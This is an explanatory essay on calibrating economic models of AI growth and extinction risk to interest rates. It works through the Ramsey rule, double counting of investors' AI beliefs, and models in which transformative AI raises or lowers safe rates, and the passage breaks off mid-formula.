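# Calibrating AI Catastrophe Models to Interest Rates That Already Reflect AI Expectations

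## What do AI catastrophe models need to know about preferences, and why look to interest rates?

Some economists have built models that weigh two possible consequences of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) against each other. AI could make economies grow far faster than they ever have, and it could, as some AI researchers warn, cause human extinction. An economist assumes some gain in growth and works out how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting in exchange. The answer depends partly on technology and partly on preferences, namely how much people care about later years compared with earlier ones and how much extra consumption is worth to people who are already rich. Nobody can observe these preferences directly, so economists often estimate them from interest rates, since an interest rate is the price at which people trade consumption today for consumption later. Choosing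 a model's parameters so that it reproduces observed facts in this way is called calibration.

### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones set out a simple version of the trade-off. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares two futures. Without the advanced AI, consumption grows at its ordinary pace. With it, everyone dies at once with probability δ, and otherwise consumption grows much faster from then on. Write U₀ for the total wellbeing of all future years without the AI, and U₁ for the total with it if humanity survives. Counting death as zero, adoption is worthwhile as long as (1 − δ)U₁ is larger than U₀. The largest δ that passes this test is the tolerated risk:

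δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

To add up wellbeing over all future years, a modeller needs a rate of pure time preference, ρ, which is the yearly rate at which they discount future wellbeing merely because it is later. At ρ = 1%, a given amount of wellbeing a century from now counts for about 37% of the same amount today, and at 3% it counts for about 5%.

The modeller also needs the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people consume more. In the standard utility function, an extra unit is worth c^(−γ) to someone who consumes c. If one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra unit is worth half as much to the first person when γ = 1, and a quarter as much when γ = 2.

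Curvature matters so much because wellbeing has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six years' consumption to the average American. With γ = 2, that makes a year of life at today's living standard worth 6 units of utility, and a year with infinite consumption worth 7. Accepting a chance of extinction then means risking 6 units a year to gain at most 1. With γ = 1 there is no ceiling, so a much larger risk can be worth taking. In Jones's simplest example, it is optimal to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction when γ = 1, but only a 4% chance when γ = 2.

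The effect of ρ is less obvious. Ordinary growth would make people rich eventually, so the extra consumption from AI does most good in the first decades, while extinction destroys the later centuries as well. A lower ρ puts more weight on those later centuries, and so the tolerated risk falls. (This holds when extra consumption is the only benefit of AI. Longer lives complicate the picture.)

The models also need a value for being alive compared with being dead, which Jones takes from estimates of what people will give up to reduce their chance of dying. Interest rates don't reveal this value, because adding a constant to the utility of every year of life doesn't change the value of an *extra* unit of consumption, which is all that matters when people decide how much to save. Saving decisions do provide information about ρ and γ.

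### From one saver's choice to the Ramsey rule

The real interest rate, r, is the return on safe lending after inflation. Someone who lends one unit of consumption this year gets back 1 + r units next year.

Take a saver who consumes c₀ this year and expects to consume c₁ next year. If she saves one more unit, she loses the wellbeing that unit would have given her now, which is its marginal utility u′(c₀). Next year she has 1 + r extra units, each worth u′(c₁), and she discounts that wellbeing by 1 + ρ because it comes a year later. If the gain is larger than the loss she should save more, and if it is smaller she should save less. She has no reason to change her plans when the two are equal:

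u′(c₀) = (1 + r) · u′(c₁) / (1 + ρ)

Now put in the standard utility function, so that u′(c) = c^(−γ), and let g be the growth of her consumption, so that c₁ = (1 + g)c₀. Rearranging gives

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ

and for rates of a few per cent this is very nearly

r = ρ + γg

This is the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, who published a mathematical theory of saving in 1928. Savers want a return because they are impatient (ρ) and because they expect to be richer later, when an extra unit of consumption will benefit them less (γg). Here g is the growth that savers *expect*. If everyone came to expect faster growth, people would want to borrow more and save less at the old interest rate, and the rate would have to rise until borrowing and saving matched again.

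The same rule can be derived in quite different settings. *How Should Benefits and Costs Be Discounted in an Intergenerational Context?* (Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, 2012) derives it for a social planner who compares a dollar for people today with a dollar for people in a future year. *Why wait?* (2026) derives it for a saver who invests the unit in physical capital instead of lending it, earns capital's return net of depreciation, and consumes the proceeds later.

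Calibration uses the rule in reverse to infer people's impatience, ρ, from the interest rate. If the real interest rate is 3%, expected growth is 2%, and γ = 1, then ρ = 3% − 1 × 2% = 1%. Without the approximation, ρ is 0.98%.

### When growth is uncertain

Real savers, unlike the one in this derivation, do not know exactly what they will consume next year, and this gives them another reason to save. Suppose a saver consumes 100 this year and will consume either 90 or 110 next year, with equal chances. With γ = 2, an extra unit next year is worth 1.23 times as much as one today if she ends up with 90, and 0.83 times as much if she ends up with 110. The average is 1.03. Her expected consumption is still 100, but the uncertainty makes an extra unit next year about 3% more valuable to her, because its value rises more in the bad case than it falls in the good one. So she saves more. Economists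 call this precautionary saving, and when everybody does it, the interest rate falls.

If the logarithm of consumption growth follows a normal distribution with mean g and standard deviation s, the rule becomes

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²s²

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use this form in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* to show that news can raise expected growth and still lower the interest rate if it makes growth uncertain enough.

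For ordinary fluctuations the extra term is small. Arrow and colleagues calculate it from American data for 1889 to 1978, when consumption growth averaged 1.8% a year with a standard deviation of 3.6%. With ρ = 0 and γ = 2, the rate would be 3.6% without the uncertainty term, which lowers it by 0.26 percentage points. Rare disasters have a bigger effect. With γ still at 2, a yearly chance of about 2% that consumption falls by 30 to 40% would lower the rate by another 1.2 to 1.6 points, on the panel's figures. Historical data are also a doubtful source for s. The panel quotes the economist Martin Weitzman's observation that people behave as though future growth were much more variable than past growth.

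### One equation, two unknowns

Even a modeller who knows r, g and s exactly cannot work out both ρ and γ from the rule. Each pair below fits an interest rate of 3% and expected growth of 2%.

| γ | Fitted ρ, no uncertainty | Fitted ρ, s = 3.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.02% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.06% |
| 1.5 | 0.0% | 0.15% |
| 2 | −1.0% | −0.74% |

The bottom row describes people who care *more* about wellbeing the later it comes. Few economists would accept that anyone is like this, but the row fits the interest rate as well as the others do.

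Modellers usually take one parameter from elsewhere and solve for the other. They mostly look for γ, but estimates of it vary widely. Arrow and colleagues cite one study that infers an average of 1.6 from how steeply Britain has taxed higher incomes since the Second World War, and another that infers 0.7 from how much development aid countries give. In the worked case, those values would imply a ρ of −0.2% and 1.6% respectively. Others estimate γ from how households shift their spending over time when interest rates change. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses a value of about 1.5, informed by a survey of 2,735 such estimates, and takes its discount rate from the range that governments conventionally use.

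Another option is to fit both parameters at once to two facts about interest rates, as *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) does. It uses the average level of rates over the first decade and the speed at which discount rates should decline at longer horizons because future rates are uncertain. This can work because a higher ρ raises the discount rate by the same amount at every horizon, while a higher γ strengthens the precautionary term, which grows with the horizon when surprises in growth tend to persist.

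As Arrow and colleagues note, γ represents people's willingness to shift consumption over time, their aversion to risk and their aversion to inequality, all in one number. More elaborate utility functions separate attitudes to time from attitudes to risk. In a model with the standard function, a γ estimated from household saving also determines how bad a gamble on extinction is.

### Measuring the real interest rate

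Most bonds promise fixed sums of money, so their yields include compensation for inflation. To get a real rate from them, a researcher has to subtract the inflation that investors expected, which is hard to know. Chow and colleagues give the example of September 2023, when American inflation was 3.7% and falling. A simple forecast from past inflation would have been about 3.7% for the coming year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. The choice between these forecasts changes the measured real rate by one percentage point, which in the worked case would be enough to turn a ρ of 1% into 0% or 2%.

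Inflation-linked government bonds avoid the problem. The US Treasury has issued them since 1997 as Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS. Their payments rise and fall with the consumer price index, so the yield is already a real rate. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, call such bonds the closest thing to a risk-free asset in countries that are unlikely to default. They also point out that yields almost always differ by maturity, so there is no single r. A modeller who uses a 20-year yield should pair it with the growth people expect over the same 20 years.

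TIPS yields are not a perfect measure either. Investors want compensation for the risk that real rates will change while they hold a long bond (a term premium) and for TIPS being harder to sell than ordinary Treasury bonds (a liquidity premium). Chow and colleagues think these distortions are probably modest, and smaller than the errors from guessing at expected inflation. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, are more worried, because the premiums vary over time. They use four statistical models of bond yields to remove the term premiums, and some of the models also remove the liquidity premiums. If γ and g are held fixed in a calibration, leaving half a percentage point of premium in the yield makes the estimate of impatience half a point too high.

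The choice of asset can matter more than any of this. Millner and Heal note that the US government has used 3% a year in cost-benefit analysis to represent the return on safe government debt, and 7% to represent the return on risky capital. The Ramsey rule as derived here applies to safe lending, so a modeller who put 7% into it would be counting a reward for bearing risk as impatience.

### Should the parameters come from markets at all?

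Economists have argued about this since at least 1996, when a chapter of a United Nations climate report distinguished two approaches (Kelleher and Wagner, 2018). *Descriptive* calibration infers the parameters from what people do, above all in financial markets. The main reason for it is opportunity cost, since a public project that earns less than the market return leaves people with less than if the money had been invested at that return. It also keeps economists from imposing their own ethics on everyone else. *Prescriptive* calibration chooses the parameters on ethical grounds. Many of the economists on Arrow and colleagues' panel agreed with Ramsey that it is indefensible to count the wellbeing of future generations for less, except to allow for the chance that they will never exist. Market rates also leave out the preferences of people who are not yet born. To infer preferences from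 an interest rate, descriptive modellers also have to know what savers believed about the future when they accepted that rate. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) finds evidence in bond yields that those beliefs now include beliefs about AI.

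## Where exactly is the circle?

Suppose savers expect AI to make them rich, or to kill them, and a modeller who infers their impatience from the interest rate assumes that they expect neither. Their reluctance to save then looks like impatience. If the modeller goes on to build AI growth and extinction into the same model, one belief has entered it twice. The argument has five steps:

1. The modeller chooses ρ or γ so that the model reproduces the real interest rate, r.
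2. That rate depends partly on what investors believe about AI growth and extinction.
3. When fitting, the modeller uses a growth rate that leaves AI out.
4. So the fitted parameter absorbs the part of the rate that comes from AI beliefs.
5. The model then adds AI growth and extinction as explicit assumptions.

How much harm this does depends on how strongly beliefs about AI move the rate.

### What a chance of AI adds to the interest rate

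Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy is at least comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Suppose investors think one of three things will happen next year. With probability h, AI kills everyone. With probability q, transformative AI arrives and makes consumption J times what it would otherwise have been. If neither happens, consumption grows at g₀, its ordinary rate without AI.

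The price of a safe bond that pays one unit next year is the average, over all the cases, of what that unit is worth today. Economists call the unit's value today in each case the stochastic discount factor.

- If consumption grows as usual, the unit is worth (1 + g₀)^(−γ) / (1 + ρ), as in the derivation of the Ramsey rule.
- If transformative AI arrives, the unit is worth J^(−γ) times as much as that, because people are J times richer and need it less.
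- If everyone is dead, the unit is worth nothing.

Weighting each value by its probability gives

1 / (1 + r) = (1 + g₀)^(−γ) / (1 + ρ) × [1 − h − q(1 − J^(−γ))]

and for small rates and probabilities this is very nearly

r = ρ + γg₀ + h + q(1 − J^(−γ))

The first two terms are the Ramsey rule for a world without AI. The last two are the AI component of the interest rate, A, which exists only because investors have beliefs about AI. The table shows how many percentage points a 1% yearly chance of each event adds to r.

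| Event | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Consumption rises tenfold | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Consumption doubles | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Consumption rises by 30% | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Consumption falls by 30% | −0.43 | −1.04 |

With J = 10 and γ = 2, an extra unit after the jump is worth a hundredth of what it otherwise would be, so the last term of the formula is 0.99q, while extinction adds h. A bondholder cares almost equally little about a payment that arrives when she is ten times richer and one that arrives when she is dead. (The tenfold rise in consumption need not happen within a year, because a 20-year bond pays out much later and nine years of 30% growth would be enough.) A disaster that people survive has the opposite effect, because the survivors badly need the money.

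Andrews and Farboodi derive the limiting case. In their model, financial assets stop affecting anyone's wellbeing after a random date, and bond prices are the same whether that date brings an existential disaster or infinite consumption. *AGI and the EMH*, a January 2023 forum post by Trevor Chow (as tmychow), Halperin and Mazlish and the forerunner of Chow and colleagues' paper, contains a numerical version. In its model, transformative AI has a yearly chance of arriving that starts at 2% and rises to 4%. If it arrives, either humanity dies out or growth jumps to 30% a year. The 30-year real interest rate is 2.8% without AI and 5.9% with it. Changing the share of arrivals that end in extinction from none to all moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

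In Jones's trade-off, one of these outcomes is the reason to build the AI and the other is the reason not to. A modeller cannot tell from the interest rate which outcome investors expect.

A change in the perceived probability of an extreme event, good or bad, is also hard to tell from a modest change in expected ordinary growth. Andrews and Farboodi find that long-dated real yields fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release around the release dates of new AI models, relative to other dates. With γ = 2, yields would fall by that much if investors cut their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 points. They would also fall by that much if investors cut their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme event by 0.098 points.

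### Do the five steps hold?

Macroeconomists do tie impatience to interest rates. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, contrast two sorts of evidence on it. In experiments with individuals, people discount the future by about 33% a year on average. Macroeconomic models typically use about 5%, a figure that ought to agree with economy-wide interest rates and with how fast economies accumulate capital. Someone who took ρ from the experiments, or from an ethical argument, would be safe from the whole problem. (How far the published models of AI catastrophe fit their parameters to rates is a separate matter.)

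The claim that rates depend on beliefs about AI is more contentious. In the LessWrong discussion of *AGI and the EMH*, one commenter argued that traders had not formed any probability of transformative AI. Prices aggregate traders' thinking, and on this view nobody with enough capital to affect prices had thought about the question. Another commenter replied that this amounts to rejecting the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all public information. The same commenter added that investors were plainly thinking hard about AI.

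If the first commenter was right, nobody can use interest rates to find out when investors expect transformative AI. But then A is zero, and a modeller can fit ρ to the rate without picking up any belief about AI. People who think markets ignore AI therefore have less reason to worry about this error.

A different objection is that investors may hold such beliefs without moving the rate much. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* points out that a bet that transformative AI will arrive early pays off when the investor is either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. An investor who expects transformative AI soon would do better to spend more now, but one person's spending has little effect on the bond market.

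Even the incentive to spend more may be weak. Another LessWrong commenter considered a woman with $5 million to spend over 50 years who learns that there is a 50% chance of the world ending in five years. At an interest rate of zero, her best plan is to raise her spending from $100,000 to $182,000 a year for those five years, then live on $91,000 a year if she survives. This raises her expected wellbeing from 82.5 to 82.9 on the commenter's scale, and plenty of people would not change their spending for so small a gain. I think we should measure A rather than infer it from what people say they believe, since a belief that doesn't change how much anyone saves or borrows can't distort a parameter fitted to the interest rate.

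The formula for A also depends on extra consumption losing value as people get richer. Chow and colleagues discuss two ways it might not. AI could bring new goods that keep extra consumption valuable, or people might care only about their consumption relative to everyone else's. In either case, J could be enormous while q(1 − J^(−γ)) stayed close to zero, but extinction would still add h. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepted that new goods prevent anyone from inferring beliefs directly from the interest rate, but still guessed that most investors who anticipate an AI boom would expect extra consumption to be worth less to them.

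Whether expected growth includes AI depends on where the modeller gets the growth figure. A historical average leaves AI out, but a survey forecast may include it. Chow and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of European economists in which 64% answered that AI would raise global growth to 4–6% a year over the next decade, although many added in comments that they expected a smaller rise. Using a forecast like that for g would keep some of the AI growth out of ρ. But if the model then adds an AI boom to a baseline growth path that already includes one, it counts the boom twice, regardless of ρ.

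The fitted parameter absorbs A by simple algebra. A modeller who leaves AI out computes ρ as r − γg₀, which by the formula equals the true ρ plus A. One who fixes ρ and solves for γ gets the true γ plus A/g₀. In Growiec and Prettner's model, people have no pure time preference and discount the future only because someone may die. An individual's death matters less to a family that values its descendants, because births can make up for it, but nothing makes up for extinction. For a family of constant size, the discount rate is exactly the yearly probability of extinction, and an economist who saw only the family's saving would mistake that entire rate for pure time preference.

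Notation can hide a belief in the same way. Chow and colleagues include the chance of death in ρ, so a higher extinction risk means a higher ρ. This convention works within one paper, but a modeller who copies a ρ defined this way and then adds extinction separately counts the risk twice, even without using bond prices.

Catastrophe models are built to take the last step, adding AI explicitly, and other models now take it too. For example, *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI's effects on growth to DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy. It tries several rates of time preference from earlier work, including the one in the 2016 version of DICE. Borrowing such a rate is a mistake only if the rate already reflects beliefs about AI, which is less likely the older it is.

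### Double counting

In the earlier worked case, r = 3%, g₀ = 2% and γ = 1. Suppose investors see a 0.5% yearly chance that AI raises consumption tenfold and a 0.05% yearly chance that it kills everyone. These beliefs add 0.45 and 0.05 percentage points to the interest rate, so A is 0.5 points and the true ρ is 0.5%. A modeller who overlooks these beliefs gets a ρ of 1%.

The modeller now adds AI to the model, with the same probabilities that investors have in mind. With ρ = 1%, the model implies an interest rate of 1% + 2% + 0.5% = 3.5%. The observed rate is still 3%, so the finished model no longer fits the fact that the modeller used to calibrate it. This makes a useful test. A modeller who suspects double counting can price a safe bond in the *complete* model, AI included, and compare the result with the rate used for fitting. (A gap can also have an innocent explanation, if the modeller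 believes that investors are wrong about AI.)

When the hidden belief concerns extinction, the modeller discounts for the same deaths twice. Suppose savers have no pure time preference and h is 0.5% a year. Humanity then has about a 61% chance of surviving the next century, so wellbeing a century from now should count for 61% as much as wellbeing today. But a modeller who fits ρ = 0.5% to the interest rate and then also multiplies by the chance of survival gives it a weight of only 37%.

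Expected growth is also counted twice. People save little because they expect to be rich, but the modeller concludes that they don't care much about the future. The modeller then adds the growth they were expecting to the model as a separate assumption.

If the modeller in the worked case had known that ρ was 0.5% and solved for γ instead, they would have got 1.25 rather than 1. The extra half a percentage point of interest adds 0.25 to γ because the modeller divides it by a growth rate of 2%. With 1% growth, the error in γ would be twice as large.

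The amount of double counting depends on what investors believe, not on what the modeller assumes. A model can include a 20% chance of extinction without any double counting if investors give extinction no thought.

### Masking

Masking occurs when AI expectations affect an interest rate without anyone noticing. In the form already discussed, a model mistakes those expectations for a preference. If the modeller in the worked case were studying pensions and never mentioned AI, the model would not count AI expectations twice, but half of its 1% ρ would still reflect them. If investors later stopped expecting anything of AI, the fitted ρ would drop to 0.5%, and the modeller would report that people had become more patient.

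In the other form, AI beliefs push the rate in both directions and the effects cancel. Suppose ρ = 1%, γ = 2, expected growth is 2% and its standard deviation, s, is 2%. With the precautionary term included, the interest rate is

1% + 2 × 2% − ½ × 4 × (2%)² = 4.92%

Now AI raises expected growth by half a point, to 2.5%. With γ = 2, this adds one point to the rate. But AI also makes growth much harder to predict. If s rises to about 7.3%, the precautionary term grows from 0.08 to 1.08 points, and the rate is 4.92% again, even though investors' views about the future have changed a great deal.

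A modeller who ignores AI altogether would fit the correct ρ here, by luck. One who corrects for only half of what has happened does worse. Suppose a survey reveals the extra half point of expected growth, and the modeller adjusts g but leaves s at 2%. The fitted ρ is now zero, a full point too low. So it isn't safe to correct a calibration for higher growth alone, unless there is some reason to think that uncertainty has stayed the same. (AI could also lower rates through other channels, such as changes in who holds wealth.)

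A chance of stagnation can have the same effect as a rise in s. To check their results, tmychow and colleagues added a 20% chance that the economy would stop growing by 2053. This reduced AI's effect on the 30-year rate in their model from an increase of about 3 percentage points to one of 2.1. They thought 20% was unrealistically high and took the result as a sign that their conclusion was robust. But it also shows that a fairly mild bad scenario can offset nearly a third of a large AI effect, even with γ = 1, which gives bad scenarios less weight than γ = 2 would.

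The possibility of a slump can offset the whole effect of possible abundance on the interest rate. With γ = 2, a 1% yearly chance that consumption rises tenfold raises the rate by 0.99 percentage points, and a 1% yearly chance that consumption falls by about 29% lowers it by the same amount. A good outcome can't raise the rate by more than its own probability, but there is no such limit on how far a bad outcome that people survive can lower it. An investor who expects either abundance or a slump may therefore accept the same interest rate as one who expects nothing unusual.

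### Two opposite uses of the Ramsey rule

The Ramsey rule relates an interest rate to tastes and beliefs, so anyone who knows two of the three can work out the third.

Chow and colleagues assume values for investors' preferences and infer their beliefs from interest rates. With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, a market that was certain of 30% growth would have a real interest rate of 31%. Rates have been much lower, so investors were not expecting such growth. In their forum post, they make the same inference while allowing for uncertain timelines. The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, far below the model's 5.9%.

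Descriptive calibration runs the other way. The modeller fixes the beliefs, usually by assuming ordinary growth and no extinction, and reads off the tastes.

Both procedures are legitimate, but each is reliable only if its assumptions are correct. Eugene Fama described a version of this difficulty in 1970 and called it the joint hypothesis problem. To say that a market has mispriced something, an economist needs a theory of the correct price, so any test of the market is also a test of the theory. A surprisingly low interest rate might mean that investors do not expect transformative AI, or that they are more patient than the economist assumed.

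The trouble starts when someone uses *one* interest rate for both purposes. Take the 1.6% rate, with growth of 1.8% and γ = 1, and assume that investors expect nothing of AI. The fitted ρ is −0.2%. Now put that ρ back into the equation to find out what investors expect of AI:

A = 1.6% − (−0.2%) − 1.8% = 0

The apparent discovery that investors expect nothing is circular, because it only restates the assumption. The result could not have been different. If the interest rate had been 6%, the fitted ρ would have been 4.2% and A would again have been zero.

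Chow and his co-authors avoided the circle. They took ρ and γ from the economic literature. When their model without AI gave 2.8% instead of 1.6%, they attributed the gap to the model's simplicity, left it uncorrected, and relied on the difference that AI made. A catastrophe model that double counts has a somewhat different fault. Its author assumes that A is zero when fitting ρ, then draws conclusions from a model in which the same investors should have anticipated AI. These two steps rest on incompatible assumptions, but the reasoning doesn't return to where it began, so "circle" is a loose name for this fault.

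### Isn't everything in economics determined jointly?

An economist might reply that none of this is a fallacy. Prices and quantities depend on each other, and nobody thinks supply and demand is a circular theory. A model should likewise solve for interest rates, tastes and expectations together.

This is correct, and it shows how to avoid the error. The modeller in the worked case can keep the AI terms in the equation while fitting, which gives ρ = 3% − 2% − 0.5% = 0.5%. The complete model then gives an interest rate of 3%, as it should, and includes each belief only once.

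The same approach works when the influence runs in both directions. Suppose society in the model decides how fast to develop AI, and more patient people choose to go more slowly. Then ρ affects h and q, which affect A, which affects the ρ that fits the interest rate. The modeller can guess ρ, work out the development path, calculate the probabilities and the AI component, and fit ρ again, repeating this until the numbers stop changing. If the numbers settle, the solution is consistent even though each one depends on the others.

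But a consistent solution may be hard to believe. If investors held the timelines in the forum post and γ were 1, matching the 1.6% rate by adjusting impatience alone would require a ρ of about −3.3%, even less plausible than the −1% in the earlier table. AI accounts for only part of the gap, since about 1.2 points of it were there before AI was added to the model. Even so, most readers will find it easier to believe that investors did not hold those timelines, or that the equation leaves out something important.

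In that case the modeller needs two sets of beliefs, the investors' for fitting ρ and the modeller's own for deciding whether AI is worth the risk. The two can differ without inconsistency. If the LessWrong commenter was right and traders weren't considering transformative AI, a modeller can set A to zero when fitting ρ and still put a large chance of extinction into the model. But the modeller can't set A to zero merely because that makes the Ramsey rule simpler.

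## What would expecting transformative AI do to interest rates and saving?

A modeller who wants to remove the AI component, A, from an interest rate has to know its sign. If A is positive, the fitted ρ is too high and the modeller should lower it, but if A is negative, lowering ρ would make the error worse. Expecting transformative AI raises interest rates sharply in some economic models and lowers them towards zero in others. The models differ mostly in who receives the gains from AI and in what people can do today to get a share of them.

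### The case for higher rates

People who expect to become rich or to die soon have less reason to save, so either expectation makes A positive. In the earlier example, the interest rate was 31% when people were certain of 30% growth.

That calculation treats the whole population as one saver. Chow and colleagues argue that the same link between growth, death and interest rates appears in two classes of more realistic models.

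In *incomplete-markets* models, people face risks they cannot insure against, such as losing a job, so they keep savings as a buffer, which lowers interest rates. But a worker who expects her wages to rise quickly still wants to spend more today, and she can do so by saving less, even if no bank will lend to her.

In *overlapping-generations* models, young people save for retirement and then live off their savings. In the simplest textbook version, with γ = 1, the young save a fixed share of their wages however much growth they expect, but faster growth still raises the interest rate. If technology makes every worker twice as productive by the time the young retire, the equivalent of twice as many workers will use the machines their savings paid for. Each machine will then earn more, and nobody will lend for less than a machine would earn. Expected extinction instead affects the interest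 rate by reducing saving, since people who may not live to retire put less aside.

Chow and colleagues apply this reasoning only to long horizons. Over a business cycle, prices adjust slowly and causation runs the other way, so high real rates depress growth.

Firms' investment plans can also push rates up. In the standard argument, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, good news about future productivity raises the expected return on capital, so firms want to invest more and compete for funds. According to Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, investment in data centres was pushing American rates up in August 2026, though weaker investment in housing was offsetting it. The Ramsey rule already covers this effect through g, because building a data centre uses resources that people could have consumed, so consumption starts lower and grows faster. But Andrews and Farboodi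 also note that firms unsure about a new technology may postpone investments they cannot reverse, which lowers rates.

### Would people who fear extinction really save less?

Suppose a woman believes there is a 50% chance the world will end tomorrow. A neighbour offers her $1 million today for her $1.5 million holiday home, which she would hand over the day after tomorrow. Many people in her position would refuse and plan for the future in which they live, even though they would be certain to keep the money and have only a 50% chance of giving up the house. If the world ends, the money does her no good unless she has already spent it on something she enjoys, and if the world survives, she is half a million dollars poorer.

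People can enjoy extra spending if they have more than a day to do it. Suppose a household plans to spread its savings evenly over 50 years, with γ = 1 and an interest rate of zero, and then learns that there is a 1% chance of extinction every year. Its best plan is to spend about 27% more than planned in the first year and then reduce spending by 1% a year. An interest rate of 1% would make it prefer level spending again, which is why a 1% hazard adds one percentage point to the rate.

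However, the household gains little by replanning, as was true of the woman with $5 million. By the household's own estimate of the risks, switching to the new plan is only as good as keeping the old one and consuming about 1% more. If people therefore leave their savings alone, extinction adds nothing to A.

### How saving and interest rates can rise together

The argument so far implies that people who expect transformative AI will save less. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), they save more, and the interest rate still rises.

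In this model, AI raises yearly productivity growth from 1.8% to 30% and takes over all human work on the day it arrives. The wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI workers. Maresca assumes that control depends on wealth. A household that owns a fraction of the economy's capital when AI arrives receives AI labour in proportion to

(kᵢ / K)^λ

where kᵢ is the household's capital, K is the average and λ measures how strongly wealth matters. With λ = 0, everyone gets an equal share. With λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour.

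Every household therefore has a reason to save more than its neighbours. But the total amount of AI labour is fixed, so when they all save more, they all give up consumption and none gains an advantage over the others. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

The extra saving makes capital plentiful, which lowers its ordinary return. Under the formula, capital also brings its owner a chance of a share in AI labour, but bonds do not, so bonds must pay enough interest to make up for it. If capital returns 2% a year and the chance of AI labour is worth another 9%, nobody will hold a bond that pays less than 11%. With arrival dates based on published AI forecasts and λ = 1, Maresca finds one-year rates of 10–16%, compared with about 3% when λ = 0.

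A rough calculation with the model's parameters shows why the effect is so large. Before AI, workers earn about 0.095 units of wages a year for each unit of capital in the economy. After AI arrives, the interest rate exceeds the growth rate by only about one percentage point, so a permanent claim on those wages is worth roughly a hundred times a single year's payment, or about 9.5 units. A 1% chance that AI arrives next year is then worth about 9.5% of the price of a unit of capital. (As households save more, wages per unit of capital fall and the bonus shrinks.)

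The result depends heavily on the assumption that only capital counts in determining who gets AI labour. If AI labour went to the wealthy regardless of how they held their wealth, bonds would carry the same bonus as capital. The two would then have to pay the same ordinary return, which falls as people save, so A would be negative. Maresca deliberately leaves open whether the rich would secure control through markets or politics, and so gives no reason why owners of capital should do better than owners of bonds.

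In the model's economy, ρ is 1% throughout. But a modeller who calibrates ρ to bond rates of 10–16% will conclude that people are very impatient, while one who calibrates it to the return on capital, or to the amount people save, will conclude that they are unusually patient.

### When the gains go to someone else

The Ramsey rule applies to the consumption of whoever holds the bonds. If AI makes the economy rich but not the bondholders, the consumption growth that matters for the interest rate may be zero or negative.

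Maresca used this point in a later model that reverses the earlier result. According to the abstract, posted on Marginal Revolution as *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, the safe rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The equity premium, the extra return investors get for holding shares, grows from 6% to more than 20%. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. Other people, whose demand sets the price of safe bonds, don't share in the capital gains, and their labour may become less valuable.

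Suppose bondholders have ρ = 2% and γ = 2. Without AI, they would expect their consumption to grow by 2% a year, and the interest rate would be 6%. Because of AI, they expect their consumption to fall by 1% a year, so the rate is 2% − 2 × 1% = 0%. A modeller who ignores AI and assumes 2% growth would infer from this rate that ρ is −4%. One who accounts for AI by using the whole economy's 11% growth would infer −22%. Including AI growth in the calibration makes the error worse when that growth goes to people other than the bondholders.

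In general, this mechanism works only if the owners of risky assets don't borrow at 0% to buy more of them, either because something limits their borrowing or because their gains are so uncertain that they too value safe savings. The effect needn't be large in today's markets, since Maresca's abstract describes the effect on bond yields as negative but muted at every maturity.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) treats AI as a disaster for ordinary investors. (Chen wrote the specification, and AI agents produced the model and most of the text.) When the disaster strikes, total consumption rises by 50% but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as much as before. The winners are founders and early investors, whose stakes the household cannot buy because the firms are private or do not exist yet. The household instead buys listed AI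 shares as partial insurance. With a 1% yearly chance of the disaster, AI shares in the model trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times.

Chen prices shares and leaves out bonds, but the same household's preferences also determine a safe rate. With γ = 4, an extra unit of consumption is worth 3.2 times as much after a 25% loss. A 1% yearly chance of that loss lowers the safe rate by about 2.4 percentage points. Extinction pulls in the opposite direction, since the dead need no savings, but about 68% of arrivals would have to end in extinction before the two effects cancelled. (The level of the rate in this model is far too high, at almost 13% without AI, so the change is more informative than the level.)

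Chen also considers a much larger event, in which total consumption rises tenfold but the household's share falls to a twentieth of its previous level, so its consumption halves. For this household, a 0.5% yearly chance of the event lowers the interest rate by almost 8 points. If the whole population shared the gains equally, the same chance of a tenfold rise would add about half a point, by the formula for jumps in consumption.

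Tax policy could reverse the sign again. If the government taxes the winners at 30% and wastes about a quarter of the money, the household's consumption rises to 3.5 times its old level because the economy has become so rich. The same 0.5% chance of AI then raises the safe rate by roughly half a point. In this model, investors with the same tastes and AI forecasts could accept interest rates more than 8 points apart just because they disagree about future tax policy.

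Chow and colleagues are therefore right that faster growth can raise interest rates in incomplete-markets models, but only if enough of the added income goes to bondholders.

### When the rich save more

Even if no one becomes poorer, AI could lower interest rates by moving income to people who save a lot of it. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, assumes that capital owners get satisfaction from holding wealth, in addition to what they get from spending it. As a result, the richer they are, the lower the return they are willing to accept. In the long run, the interest rate is

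R = ρ / (1 + θW)

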